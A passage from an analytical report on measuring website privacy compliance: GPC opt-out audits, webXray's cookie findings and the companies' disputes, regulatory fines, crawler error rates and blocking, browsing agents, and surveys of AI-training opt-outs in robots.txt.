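| April 2024 | 3,566 | 1,620 (45%) |

The December figure is close to the 46.1% that Aziz and Wilson found in the same month with only one of these strings. More sites had a string by the end of the four months, but the share of those with a string that recorded the opt-out barely changed. Among sites with signs of selling data, only a third had a string, so a crawler could confirm a recorded opt-out on roughly 15%. Some of the rest may honor GPC in ways that leave no string.

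This measure covers only what the site records, and `gpc.json` is a weak record because it does not concern the particular visitor. Most of the researchers work at Wesleyan University, which helped found GPC, as Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* discloses. They therefore have a stake in the signal, but anyone with a browser can check the strings they read.

### The webXray audit and the companies' replies

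The largest recent test, by the privacy company webXray, looked at cookies instead of consent strings. WebXray's founder, Timothy Libert, oversaw cookie policy at Google until 2023. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, webXray loaded 7,634 popular sites in March 2026, using an unmodified copy of Chrome at a residential address in California. It loaded them once with the GPC opt-out signal and once without. With GPC on, 4,170 sites (55%) still set advertising cookies.

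For each advertising company, webXray then calculated a failure rate:

failure rate = advertising cookies set with GPC on / advertising cookies set with GPC off

A cookie that appears on 100 sites counts 100 times.

| Company | Share of sites where webXray found it | Cookies with GPC on | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 77% | 11,021 | 86% |
| Meta | 21% | 1,293 | 69% |
| Microsoft | 35% | 7,550 | 50% |

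MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the same audit: 7,587 sites and 87% for Google.

The rate is a ratio of two totals, although news reports have described it as the share of cases in which a company kept tracking. Google's 86% means that it set 14% fewer cookies when the signal was on. Site owners may have caused some of that reduction. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that a vendor's standard code should respond to GPC either always or never, and assumes that the rates fall in between because some sites have customised the code. The rate therefore measures vendors and sites together. With only one visit per condition, it cannot show what happened on any single site, though chance differences should largely cancel out over thousands of sites.

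The evidence against Google and Microsoft comes from individual exchanges between browser and server. Google's advertising server responded to a request containing `Sec-GPC: 1` with a command to set an advertising cookie named `IDE`. Microsoft's server did the same with `MUID`, a cookie that lasts a year. For Meta, webXray examined the tracking code the company gives site owners and found that it never checks whether the browser has GPC switched on.

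All three companies dispute the audit. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* carries their statements:

- Google calls the audit a "fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work". It says that it honors the opt-outs that advertisers and publishers provide, as the law requires. This suggests that Google expects the site to pass on the visitor's choice.
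- Microsoft says that when it receives GPC, it stops sharing the user's personal data with third parties for personalised advertising. It adds that some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes, and that it may set and read these despite the signal.
- Meta calls the audit a "blatant marketing ploy". It says that GPC restricts how companies share data, not how they collect it, and that it already requires advertisers to send only information they have the right to share.

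According to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), Libert responded to Google by citing his own work on its cookie policy. That work makes him a well-informed critic, but citing it adds no evidence about what Google does with the cookies.

The companies do not deny in these replies that the cookies appeared. They dispute what the cookies do and who has to act on the signal. A crawl could test Google's account by varying both GPC and the site's own opt-out message. If Google stopped setting `IDE` only when the site sent its message, Google's description of its products would be right, and the failure would begin with sites that do not send one. A regulator or court would still have to decide whether Google may ignore the header it receives directly. Microsoft's internal logs would show whether the `MUID` value from an opted-out browser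 later helps to select advertisements. Meta's logs could show whether it uses pixel data from opted-out browsers for advertising, but whether its distinction between sharing and collecting is valid is a question of law.

An auditor without access to logs can check which advertisements an opted-out visitor sees on other sites. Consumer Reports tested 40 retailers this way, and 12 appeared to show targeted advertisements elsewhere despite GPC. This method comes closer than counting cookies to observing how companies use data, but the sample was small.

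webXray has a commercial interest in finding violations. It markets its tool to lawyers looking for privacy cases and to businesses checking their own compliance, and it offers the full dataset to subscribers. The interest matters most for its estimate that the sites face $5.8 billion in liability. To get this figure, webXray multiplied the 4,170 sites by the average of six past penalties, as if the law covered every site and regulators would penalise each one like a large company. One of the six, against Ford, concerned friction in the opt-out process, judging by the announcement linked in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*. The cookie counts are less open to this objection because anyone can repeat the test, and Aziz and Wilson, who are academics, had also found that GPC changed little.

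### Telling a site's fault from a vendor's

A different design can show whether a site or a vendor is at fault. For *Are ad tech vendors in Europe ignoring user consent signals?*, Adalytics, a firm that studies digital advertising, had volunteers in four European countries give partial consent under the TCF, the European consent framework. A volunteer might allow one vendor to show basic ads but refuse all other vendors and purposes. The volunteer then saved these choices, decoded the consent string, and watched the requests that followed.

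An auditor can learn more by consenting to one purpose and one vendor than by refusing everything. Many sites set a default string that grants no permissions before the visitor clicks anything, and a full refusal may look much the same. A partial-consent string is distinctive, so when it appears in a request, the auditor knows that it reflects the visitor's actual choice. The auditor can also compare the permitted vendor with the refused ones on the same page.

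| What the auditor sees after saving | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| the stored string permits something the visitor refused | the site or its consent platform |
| the stored string is right, but a request carries a different one | the company that sent the request |
| the right string arrives, and a vendor without permission tracks the visitor anyway | the vendor |

Adalytics looked mainly for cookie syncing, in which two companies exchange the identifiers they have each given a browser so they can combine their records. On one news site, the advertising company AppNexus received a sync request that named another firm and carried a consent string recording a full refusal. AppNexus's server returned an error with the words "failed due to privacy signals". Vendors can therefore act on the string in a way that outsiders can see.

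On wsj.com, a volunteer with a German address used a new copy of Chrome, allowed only the purpose "select basic ads" and switched off hundreds of vendors by hand. Adalytics reports that the stored consent string matched these choices, so the site and its consent platform had recorded them correctly. Across all its tests, the firm names Amazon, Google, Criteo and The Trade Desk among the companies that appeared to keep building profiles after a user objected.

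Adalytics ignored all traffic from before the volunteer saved the choices, because a mistake by the site could have caused it. This does not fully separate the site's faults from the vendors'. The Trade Desk had set a year-long identifier cookie on wsj.com before the volunteer could click anything. Because the cookie stays in the browser, a later request may carry an identifier that exists only because of the site's earlier mistake. Adalytics also tested only a handful of sites, by hand, so the results can show that vendors fail but not how often.

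Some failures are the fault of both the sender and the recipient of a request. Requests under the TCF carry a flag that indicates whether the GDPR applies, and a vendor that receives a "no" may disregard the consent string. Adalytics analysed crawls from Germany and Finland and found the flag on 35,389 sites. On 28,941 of them (82%), at least one request had the flag wrongly set to "no". Someone on the sending side made the error, but the vendor could have checked the flag against the visitor's IP address.

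### Penalties for ignored signals

American regulators now penalise companies for ignoring opt-out signals. California's attorney general brought the first case, against Sephora, in 2022. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, brought several of the later ones.

| Company | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million |
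| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | $1.1 million |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 in California, $150,000 in Minnesota |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million |

Most of these cases involved other failings as well, so the amounts are not a price for ignoring GPC alone.

The Polaris case resembles a small audit. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) summarises the order against Polaris, a maker of snowmobiles and other powersports vehicles. Some trackers on the company's site did not respond to GPC. The site also told visitors to click "Decline All" to opt out of targeted advertising, but in one of the agency's tests the click triggered a Meta pixel that shared personal information. De La Torre notes that a test can miss such a transfer if it begins only after the panel closes. The Adalytics procedure can miss it for this reason, because it starts once the choices are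 saved.

Cookie syncing increased the number of violations. Some trackers sent the visitor's browser to an advertising company to match cookies, which caused code in the browser to send personal information to other companies. The agency counted each prohibited transfer separately and found at least five violations per affected visit. Polaris settled without admitting liability, and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The agency conducted the investigation jointly with Minnesota, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026) calls the result there the first enforcement of that state's privacy law.

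Regulators have also started to order companies to audit themselves. Under the decision described in CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), Hertz must test every quarter whether opt-outs work across different browsers and mobile platforms, on both its test and live sites. When it publishes figures on privacy requests, it must state how many opt-outs arrived through a signal. Polaris must check its trackers quarterly for three years. These companies can inspect their own tag settings and contracts, which an outside crawler cannot see.

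The Polaris order is also relevant to Meta's reply to webXray. The agency treated data that left the site through a Meta pixel as sharing, and held the site's owner responsible for it. A CalPrivacy official said of the Hertz case that companies cannot "shift responsibility to others". Both are consistent with Google's and Meta's position that sites have their own duties, but they leave open whether an advertising company may ignore a GPC header that reaches its own servers.

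## How often the audit itself is wrong

A crawler can misread a consent string, press the wrong button or fail to load a page, and each mistake affects the published rate. Auditors therefore check samples of their results by hand. Most of these checks are small, and they test some steps of the audit much better than others.

### Checks by hand

In the California crawls, Aziz and Wilson had to establish whether a site offered the opt-out function, `__uspapi()`. They revisited 50 of the sites where the crawler had found the function and saw it on 49, a false-positive rate of 2%. The value of the string matched the crawler's record in 96% of cases. For the crawl with GPC switched on, they did the same check and confirmed the function on 47 of 50 sites, a false-positive rate of 6%. They also revisited 50 sites that loaded advertising or analytics code but where the crawler had not found the function,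 and none of them had it.

Samples of 50 leave wide margins of error. At the usual 95% confidence level, one error in 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 11%, and three errors with 1% to 17%. These ranges overlap, so there is no good evidence that the crawler did worse with GPC on. Where the check found no misses in 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Some 5,600 sites in that crawl had advertising or analytics code but no detected function, so the crawler could have missed the function on more than 300 of them, compared with the roughly 820 sites where it found one.

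Crawlers read fixed formats more reliably than text written for people. Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, compared their Californian crawler with manual visits to 100 sites. It was 97% accurate on US Privacy Strings and made no errors on `gpc.json` files. But it missed three opt-out links because one was a button and two had unusual labels, such as "Your California Privacy Rights". It was 89% accurate at finding privacy policies, and every error was a miss, so an audit with this crawler would wrongly record some sites as having no policy.

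Yu and colleagues tested their whole system, from the rented server to the tracker list, on just ten sites. It recorded 186 of 189 tracker connections and no false ones. A system that handles one page badly may miss several connections at once, so these are not 189 independent tests.

Some accuracy figures leave out failures of the crawl. *SST-Guard* (2026) presents a tool that detects Google Analytics when it runs through a site's own server. When the researchers checked the tool's misses by hand, they found that some occurred because the crawler had failed to operate the consent banner, so the analytics never started, or because the site had recognised the crawler as a bot. They corrected the labels for these cases before calculating their results, so the published accuracy measures only the classifier, and the complete audit would miss more.

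### Sites that drop out

Sites that fail to load often leave a bigger gap in an audit than misread strings do. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, crawled 3,000 sites from the UK in May 2026, and 939 (31%) did not load. Many of these were technical addresses that nobody visits, such as akamai.net. But the crawler also tried only the encrypted version of each address and didn't add "www." when the bare name failed. Four months later the researchers tried these alternatives, and 157 of the 939 responded, including delta.com and ge.com.

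Sites for which a scanner returns no results may differ from the rest. In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) submitted 64,074 domains to Blacklight, a scanner that loads a site and reports its trackers. They got results for 34,078 (53%) and assumed that the others were missing completely at random. This is doubtful because, by their totals, the domains with results averaged about 140 visits from the study's panel of Americans, while those without averaged about 51.

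A success rate can also be high because of how the sites were selected. Yu and colleagues successfully crawled 95.1% of their sites, but they had already removed every site that failed to load or required visitors to prove they were human. Even so, only 420 of their 525 globally popular sites loaded in all ten countries.

Even when a site loads, the crawler may press the wrong button. BannerClick, an earlier tool that finds buttons by keyword, pressed "not accept" instead of "accept" on 13 of 444 sites. In a comparison of accepting and refusing, this error makes refusing look less effective than it is. Clarke and Mehrnezhad reused BannerClick's word lists and added a filter for qualifying words such as "only" and "without".

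Consent platforms may cause some audit errors on purpose. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had to work around platform code designed to hide how it worked and to prevent automation. They thought platforms would probably also change their code to avoid automated checks by regulators. Such errors would be most common on the platforms that least want an inspection.

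### Browsing agents and ordinary crawlers

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared four ordinary crawlers, which follow fixed rules, with two browsing agents, which use a language model to decide what to click. The comparison covered 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026. The study also recorded 26 people browsing some of the same sites.

On sites where every crawler reached at least six pages, the standard Chromium crawler was blocked on only 0.2% of landing pages, the first page of each visit, but on 10.4% of the next five pages. Neither agent was blocked more often after the landing page. The standard crawler's increase also largely disappeared when the researchers replaced Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, with a modified version that is harder to detect. This change did not increase the number of trackers recorded.

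A person revisiting sites cannot measure this kind of blocking. Aziz and Wilson met a blocking CAPTCHA on two of 200 manual visits from the crawler's addresses, so they estimated that anti-crawler measures affected about 1% of their sites. But a site that recognises automated browsers would have let these manual visits through. Their crawler may still have escaped most blocking because, like one of the two agents, it controlled Chrome directly rather than through Playwright.

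On pages with a consent management platform, the agents also found trackers from 1.80 to 2.16 times as many organisations as an ordinary crawler sent to the same addresses. On other pages the ratio was 1.29 to 1.42. In a separate crawl, the researchers logged the clicks of one agent instructed to dismiss anything that blocked the page. It explicitly gave consent 201 times and refused it once. Within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, scripts from an average of 9.2 new third-party domains appeared, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

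The comparison with people shows errors in both directions.

| | Ordinary crawlers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| share of the trackers people met that the crawler also recorded | 58–68% | 82–87% |
| share of the crawler's trackers that people also met | 65–70% | 48–49% |

The agents recorded more trackers than people did partly because they stayed longer on each page. People typically spent five to seven seconds on a page, and the agents spent more than 20. When the researchers cut one agent's recordings to the length of the human visits, its surplus disappeared. The other agent still recorded 1.28 times as many trackers as people did. The human sample is small, and the researchers did not record what participants chose in consent banners.

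These results show most clearly that estimates of how much tracking people encounter are too low for visitors who accept it. They do not justify doubling published violation rates, because much of the additional tracking probably followed consent, which may make it lawful. An agent that audits refusals would need strict instructions never to accept tracking, or it would report permitted tracking as a violation.

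Blocking has a more predictable effect on a paired crawl. If a share *b* of pages is blocked on both visits, those pages show no tracking either time. The measured effect of opting out then shrinks from *E* to (1 − *b*)*E*, assuming the blocked pages would have responded like the others. If *b* is 10.4%, the crawl measures about 90% of the effect, so blocking on this scale cannot explain why GPC changed so little in California.

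Crawlers can also cause the behaviour they count. In another test by Sakib and colleagues, scripts requested details of the graphics hardware, which can help identify a browser, on 1.3% of pages when the browser started normally and on 44.8% of the same pages when Playwright started it. The researchers suspect that many of these scripts were checking for bots.

### How many flagged sites are really in breach

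Suppose an audit covers 10,000 sites, and 5% of them are in breach. The crawler detects 90% of the breaches and raises a false alarm on 2% of the compliant sites. It therefore flags 450 of the 500 sites in breach and 190 of the 9,500 compliant sites. Of the 640 flagged sites, 450 (70%) are actually in breach.

With *p* for the share of sites in breach, *s* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

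*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| half as many missed breaches (*s* = 95%) | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| half as many false alarms (*f* = 1%) | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| half of all sites in breach (*p* = 50%) | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

When breaches are rare, false alarms matter much more than misses, because there are 19 compliant sites for every one in breach. They also inflate the overall rate, here from 5% to 6.4%. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct this. If *q* is the share of sites flagged,

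*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05

The correction recovers the true rate but does not identify the 190 sites that the audit wrongly accused.

Few audits publish both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The manual check by Bouhoula and colleagues reports both for undeclared cookie purposes. The detection rate was 91% and the false-alarm rate 0.5%, and 77 of the 79 flags were correct. The 2% from the California crawls is not comparable with *f* because it is the share of detections that were wrong, which is 30% in the example above. It also concerns whether a function exists, not whether anyone broke a rule.

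Rare findings need the most checking because even a low false-alarm rate can account for many of them. Smith and colleagues found false or improper consent strings on 48 of 2,230 sites, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for about 22 of those. But 29 of the 48 sites used the same Polish consent platform, and random errors would not cluster like this. The cluster could come from a single systematic error in handling that platform's banner, which manually refusing consent on a few of those sites would reveal.

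### When a transmission is not a breach

An audit can record traffic perfectly and still be wrong about violations. For example, Google's Consent Mode lets a site pass the visitor's choice to Google's scripts. In its advanced version, those scripts still run after a refusal and send what Google calls "cookieless pings".

Mertens, Bielova and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Trust Your Tag Neither*, installed Google's script on an otherwise empty website, so that no other company's code could affect the result. After a full refusal, the script neither set nor sent cookies. Instead of the usual identifier from a cookie, it sent a random value that changed on every page. It otherwise sent the same data as after full acceptance, including the page's complete address, search terms, language, screen resolution and operating system.

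Google describes these pings as anonymised and uses them to model the behaviour of visitors who refused. Mertens and colleagues argue that the details could identify someone when combined with the IP address, so Google may be processing personal data without a legal basis. An audit would flag every site with this setup if it counted requests to Google and pass them all if it counted only cookies, but neither count would establish whether the processing is legal.

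Since February 2026, British law has not required consent for analytics cookies used to improve a service, or for cookies used for security and fraud detection, though sites must still inform visitors and let them opt out. EU law has no equivalent exemption for analytics, so an analytics cookie set before the visitor consents can be lawful in Britain but unlawful in the EU.

The law may also not apply to the site. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found no cookie notice on 1,003 of the 2,061 sites that loaded, and they count each of these as a violation in their summary of results. They concede elsewhere that some may fall outside British law or use only essential cookies. The most common number of tracking requests on these sites was zero. Another 530 sites had a notice that failed their test. The share of sites in violation is 74% if every missing notice counts and 26% if none does, a far larger difference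 than any error in reading the page would make.

Aziz and Wilson warn against treating the presence of `__uspapi()` as a site's own admission that California's privacy law covers it, because any script on the page can install the function without the site owner's knowledge.

Careful researchers word their findings accordingly. Mertens and colleagues refer only to "potential legal violations". *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), which studies browser functions that Google built for advertising, calls their use after a refusal "consent-inconsistent usage", a term that describes the mismatch without making a legal claim.

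### What happens outside the browser

Server-side tracking removes the evidence that most crawls depend on. A site can have the browser send data to an address on the site's own domain, and the site's server can then forward the data to Google. Because the browser contacts no third party, checking its requests against a list of third-party trackers finds nothing. *SST-Guard* looks for traces that remain in the browser, such as cookies and variables in the page's code. On themeisle.com, it detected Google Analytics from these traces but could not recognise the requests themselves because the site had encoded them. No browser-side tool can establish where the data go after they reach the site's server.

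Recipients also create data that never appear in a request. According to its documentation, Google derives a visitor's city and country from the IP address. Mertens and colleagues conclude that neither traffic analysis nor a company's disclosures are enough on their own to identify everything the company collects.

An audit can miss a violation that takes place between servers, and it can report a violation when the recipient discarded the data. A person who revisits the site manually won't find either error, because they see the same side of the exchange as the crawler.

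### Whether the auditor should obey robots.txt

Auditors also have to decide whether to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site gives instructions to crawlers. If they obey it, a site can avoid inspection by adding two lines to the file. If they ignore it, they override the site's declared preference about crawling to test whether companies respect other declared preferences.

Skipping sites that bar crawlers makes an audit's estimates less certain. Matte and colleagues skipped 3,633 such sites and found the TCF on 6.2% of the 22,949 they visited. Across both groups, the true share could be anywhere from 5.4%, if none of the skipped sites used it, to 19%, if all of them did. The extremes are unlikely, but the crawl cannot narrow the range.

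Aziz and Wilson ignored the file but spread their visits to each site over five minutes to limit the burden on servers. Sakib and colleagues also ignored it, arguing that they were measuring ordinary browsing and not indexing content. They visited at most ten pages per site with each crawler and never opened parallel sessions on the same site.

These limits address the load on a server, but not the owner's wish to keep crawlers out. The Californian crawler used the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site owner could not have blocked it by name. Identifying the crawler respects the owner's choice better, but it also lets a site comply only when the auditor visits.

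An auditor could obey robots.txt in the main crawl and have people visit a random sample of the sites it bars, since the file addresses automated crawlers. The sample would take some manual work but would show whether those sites behave differently from the crawled ones. Obeying robots.txt matters more when the audit tests whether AI companies obey it, because an auditor who ignores the file would be doing what the audit is meant to detect.

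## Surveys of websites' opt-outs from AI training

Websites usually state their refusal of AI training in a public file or in their home page's code, so a survey can collect millions of these statements within weeks. The share of sites that refuse ranges from under 1% in some surveys to more than half in others, mostly because researchers chose different sites and counted different things. Some of the variation comes from companies that set opt-outs on their customers' behalf.

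### What each form refuses

A training opt-out can take at least five forms, which differ in scope.

| Form | Example | What the example refuses |
|---|---|---|
| rule for a named crawler | `User-agent: GPTBot` with `Disallow: /` | fetching by OpenAI's training crawler |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | `tdm-reservation: 1` | all text and data mining |
| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | training, while allowing search |
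| IETF working-group draft | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | training of generative models |
| shared training token | `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` with `Disallow: /` | training by any company that reads the token |

`Google-Extended`, a name widely used in robots.txt rules, does not belong to a crawler. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a way for websites to tell Google whether it may train its Gemini models on pages it has already collected and use those pages to supply facts for Gemini's answers. It does not cover the AI summaries in Google Search.

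The TDM Reservation Protocol uses the EU copyright directive's term "text and data mining", and it also covers mining for purposes other than training models. A site can put the reservation in a file, a response header or a tag on the page. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. *Content Signals in robots.txt*, from specification.website, lists three uses that a site can allow or refuse separately in a robots.txt line: search, input to AI answers, and training.

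The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common format for opt-outs for almost two years and has two drafts, neither of which is a standard yet. The first, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines training as changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content. It defines search as directing users to the original page, a definition that excludes summaries. The draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the group had mostly settled both definitions by early November but was still arguing about a third category, for the use of pages in AI answers.

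The second draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), attaches these preferences to pages. It also proposes that later changes to robots.txt do not apply to copies already fetched, so an auditor would need to check the preference in force when the crawler fetched the page. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a public training dataset filtered from Common Crawl. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages. Under the draft's rule, none of that text counts as a mismatch.

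In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposes that website owners write an ordinary robots.txt group for an invented user agent, `__usage_ai-training`. Existing crawler software can read such a group without changes to the file format. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic (where Kelley works) and OpenAI announced support for the proposal at the end of October 2026, while the working group was still arguing. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper expects that adoption by these four companies could make it the standard in practice.

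The token's scope will differ between companies. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Google will also stop Gemini from using the page to support its answers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* mentions only the training of foundation models. A rule for all crawlers never matches the token, so existing files will not count as opting out, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A survey in 2027 will therefore have to look for a line naming the token, which hardly any site had in 2026.

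### Five national webs

The largest survey of ordinary sites is Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). It started from every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026. In October, Lawenda's crawler collected each site's robots.txt, the headers and tags of its home page, and three other files that can hold an opt-out. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

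A site counted as opting out if it barred a generative AI crawler by name from the whole site, carried `ai-train=no` or a similar machine-readable signal, or refused in plain words in one of the files. Sites that barred all crawlers did not count, because such a rule doesn't mention AI. Including them would raise the range to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

Robots.txt rules and Content Signals made up more than 93% of opt-outs in every country. Lawenda found refusals under the TDM Reservation Protocol on only 1 to 173 domains per country, although it is the only one of these formats designed for the directive's exception. Among sites that barred AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) named the crawlers of only one company. Between 47% and 82% left Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, unblocked, so a developer could still obtain their pages from Common Crawl's archive.

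The detection seems reliable. Lawenda's classifier agreed with separate labels on all but one site in a test sample of 300. A language model produced those labels without seeing the classifier's results, but the two could still make some of the same mistakes. A further check for missed opt-outs put the share of opt-outs that the classifier found at 76% or more.

### Matching files to templates

Most site owners do not write their own robots.txt. A shop platform or hosting company generates it, so thousands of sites share the same file apart from details such as the domain name. Lawenda used this to work out who had set each opt-out, and sorted the files into four groups:

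- **Vendor default:** the file matches the template of a company that adds the opt-out unless the customer changes it. Three companies fell into this group: the shop platforms Shoptet and IdoSell, and the German hosting company PixelX.
- **Vendor option:** the file matches a template whose opt-out the customer has to switch on, as at Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace.
- **Shared file:** the file matches no template but is identical, byte for byte, on at least two sites that opt out.
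- **Individual file:** everything else.

Lawenda identified the shop platforms' customers by features unrelated to AI, such as the addresses of the shopping cart and product filters. The sample therefore included shops without the opt-out, so Lawenda could calculate the share of shops with each setting. IdoSell's block was present on 95.2% of its Polish shops, and Shoptet's line on 60% to 67% of its shops in its three main markets. By contrast, at most 2.1% of the sites behind Cloudflare used its managed file, and 0.19% of live Squarespace sites had switched on the AI setting.

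Shoptet's line is `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. To confirm that it was a default, Lawenda read the platform's help pages and looked at a trial shop, where the same values were already selected. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026.

That one release accounts for most of the Czech result. Defaults set 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, nearly all of them through Shoptet. Without its template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. A survey in July would probably have found rates close to the lower figures. In the other three countries, defaults set 15% to 20% of opt-outs. Platforms also account for most of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany, which shrank from 3.24 to 0.33 percentage points when Lawenda adjusted for them. Five countries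 are too few to separate the effect of national copyright laws from other national differences, so the study does not test it.

Even among the individual files, 43% were labeled as generated by software, probably from templates that Lawenda had not identified. If small differences between files are ignored, only 0.23% to 0.44% of all sites have an opt-out file of their own.

### The sites missing from Common Crawl's lists

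Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars it rarely enters Common Crawl's archives or any list of domains drawn from them. A survey that starts from such a list therefore misses sites because they opted out. Lawenda could measure this error only in Slovakia, where the registry publishes every registered domain. In a random sample of 10,000 of those domains, 7,787 sites were reachable, and about a quarter of these were on Common Crawl's list.

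| | On the list | Not on the list | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| reachable sites | 2,010 | 5,777 | 7,787 |
| opt-outs that name CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% | 2.1% |
| other opt-outs | 2.59% | 2.03% | 2.2% |
| all opt-outs | 2.94% | 4.78% | 4.30% |

The list gives a rate of 2.94%, but the true figure is about 4.30%, so it misses roughly a third of the opt-outs that a list of its size should contain. The whole gap comes from sites that name CCBot. Other opt-outs are slightly more common on the list, though the difference could be due to chance. Lawenda concedes that the result is close to true by definition, since a crawler cannot record a site that blocks it. The size of the gap was unknown, though, and may differ in the other four countries.

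The error also distorts who appears to set the opt-outs. Defaults account for 71% of Slovak opt-outs on the list but only 30% in the random sample, where individual files account for 47%. Cloudflare's managed file bars CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used the file were missing from the list. The range of 15% to 78% for defaults is therefore probably too high for the national webs as a whole. An auditor who samples sites from Common Crawl's archive has the same problem and would test developers mainly against platform settings, missing many owners who refused more broadly.

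### Why popular sites give other answers

Opt-outs spread quickly once site owners could name AI crawlers in robots.txt. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would follow robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 domains behind three public training datasets. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in those datasets in April 2023 and more than 5% of it by April 2024. For the most actively maintained domains, the share was more than a quarter. *Consent in Crisis* also counted restrictions by domain, and found them on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same datasets.

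Later surveys show the same split. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied the million most visited sites according to Chrome usage data. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 technology startups.

| Sites | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sites on Common Crawl's list (Lawenda) | October 2026 | any training opt-out | 0.70% |
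| startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | block of a training crawler | 3.2% |
| random Slovak sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | any training opt-out | 4.3% |
| top million sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | August–September 2025 | block of GPTBot | 10.6% |
| top thousand sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | August–September 2025 | block of GPTBot | 25.2% |
| German sites in the world's top 10,000 (Lawenda) | October 2026 | any training opt-out | 31.3% |
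| news outlets (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | block of GPTBot | 34.2% |
| news outlets rated highly factual (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | block of GPTBot | 55.4% |

Popular sites barely affect a national average because there are so few of them. In Lawenda's five countries, about 1% of sites appear in the Tranco popularity ranking, and they opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. Suppose 7% of popular sites opt out and 0.6% of the others do. The rate for the whole country is then

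0.01 × 7% + 0.99 × 0.6% ≈ 0.7%

One survey of this country could correctly report 7% and another 0.7%. Which figure matters depends on the question. A developer's dataset holds far more text from a large newspaper than from a plumber's home page, so the share of sites that opt out understates the share of text covered by opt-outs.

Estimates also depend on what counts as an opt-out. Of the robots.txt files in the top million, 35.9% had rules for particular crawlers, and 19.9% of those, or about 7% of all files, named GPTBot. The figure of 10.6% must therefore include many sites that bar every crawler, which Lawenda left out. Counting mentions of a crawler would be an even worse measure of opt-outs. Mehri and colleagues found GPTBot named in 98 of their startups' files, but only 11 blocked it. Most of the others named it without restricting the pages tested.

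The surveys disagree most about terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one of the datasets they studied, whereas Lawenda estimates that fewer than 0.1% of sites have an opt-out in their terms. Lawenda counted sites instead of text, and searched only for refusals of AI training or of text and data mining. That search excluded general bans on automated access, which are common on large commercial sites.

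### Whether a default is the owner's choice

Lawenda calls an opt-out that an intermediary sets for its users "delegated consent". Under the EU copyright directive, an opt-out must come from the rights holder, and the courts have not settled whether a platform's default meets that condition.

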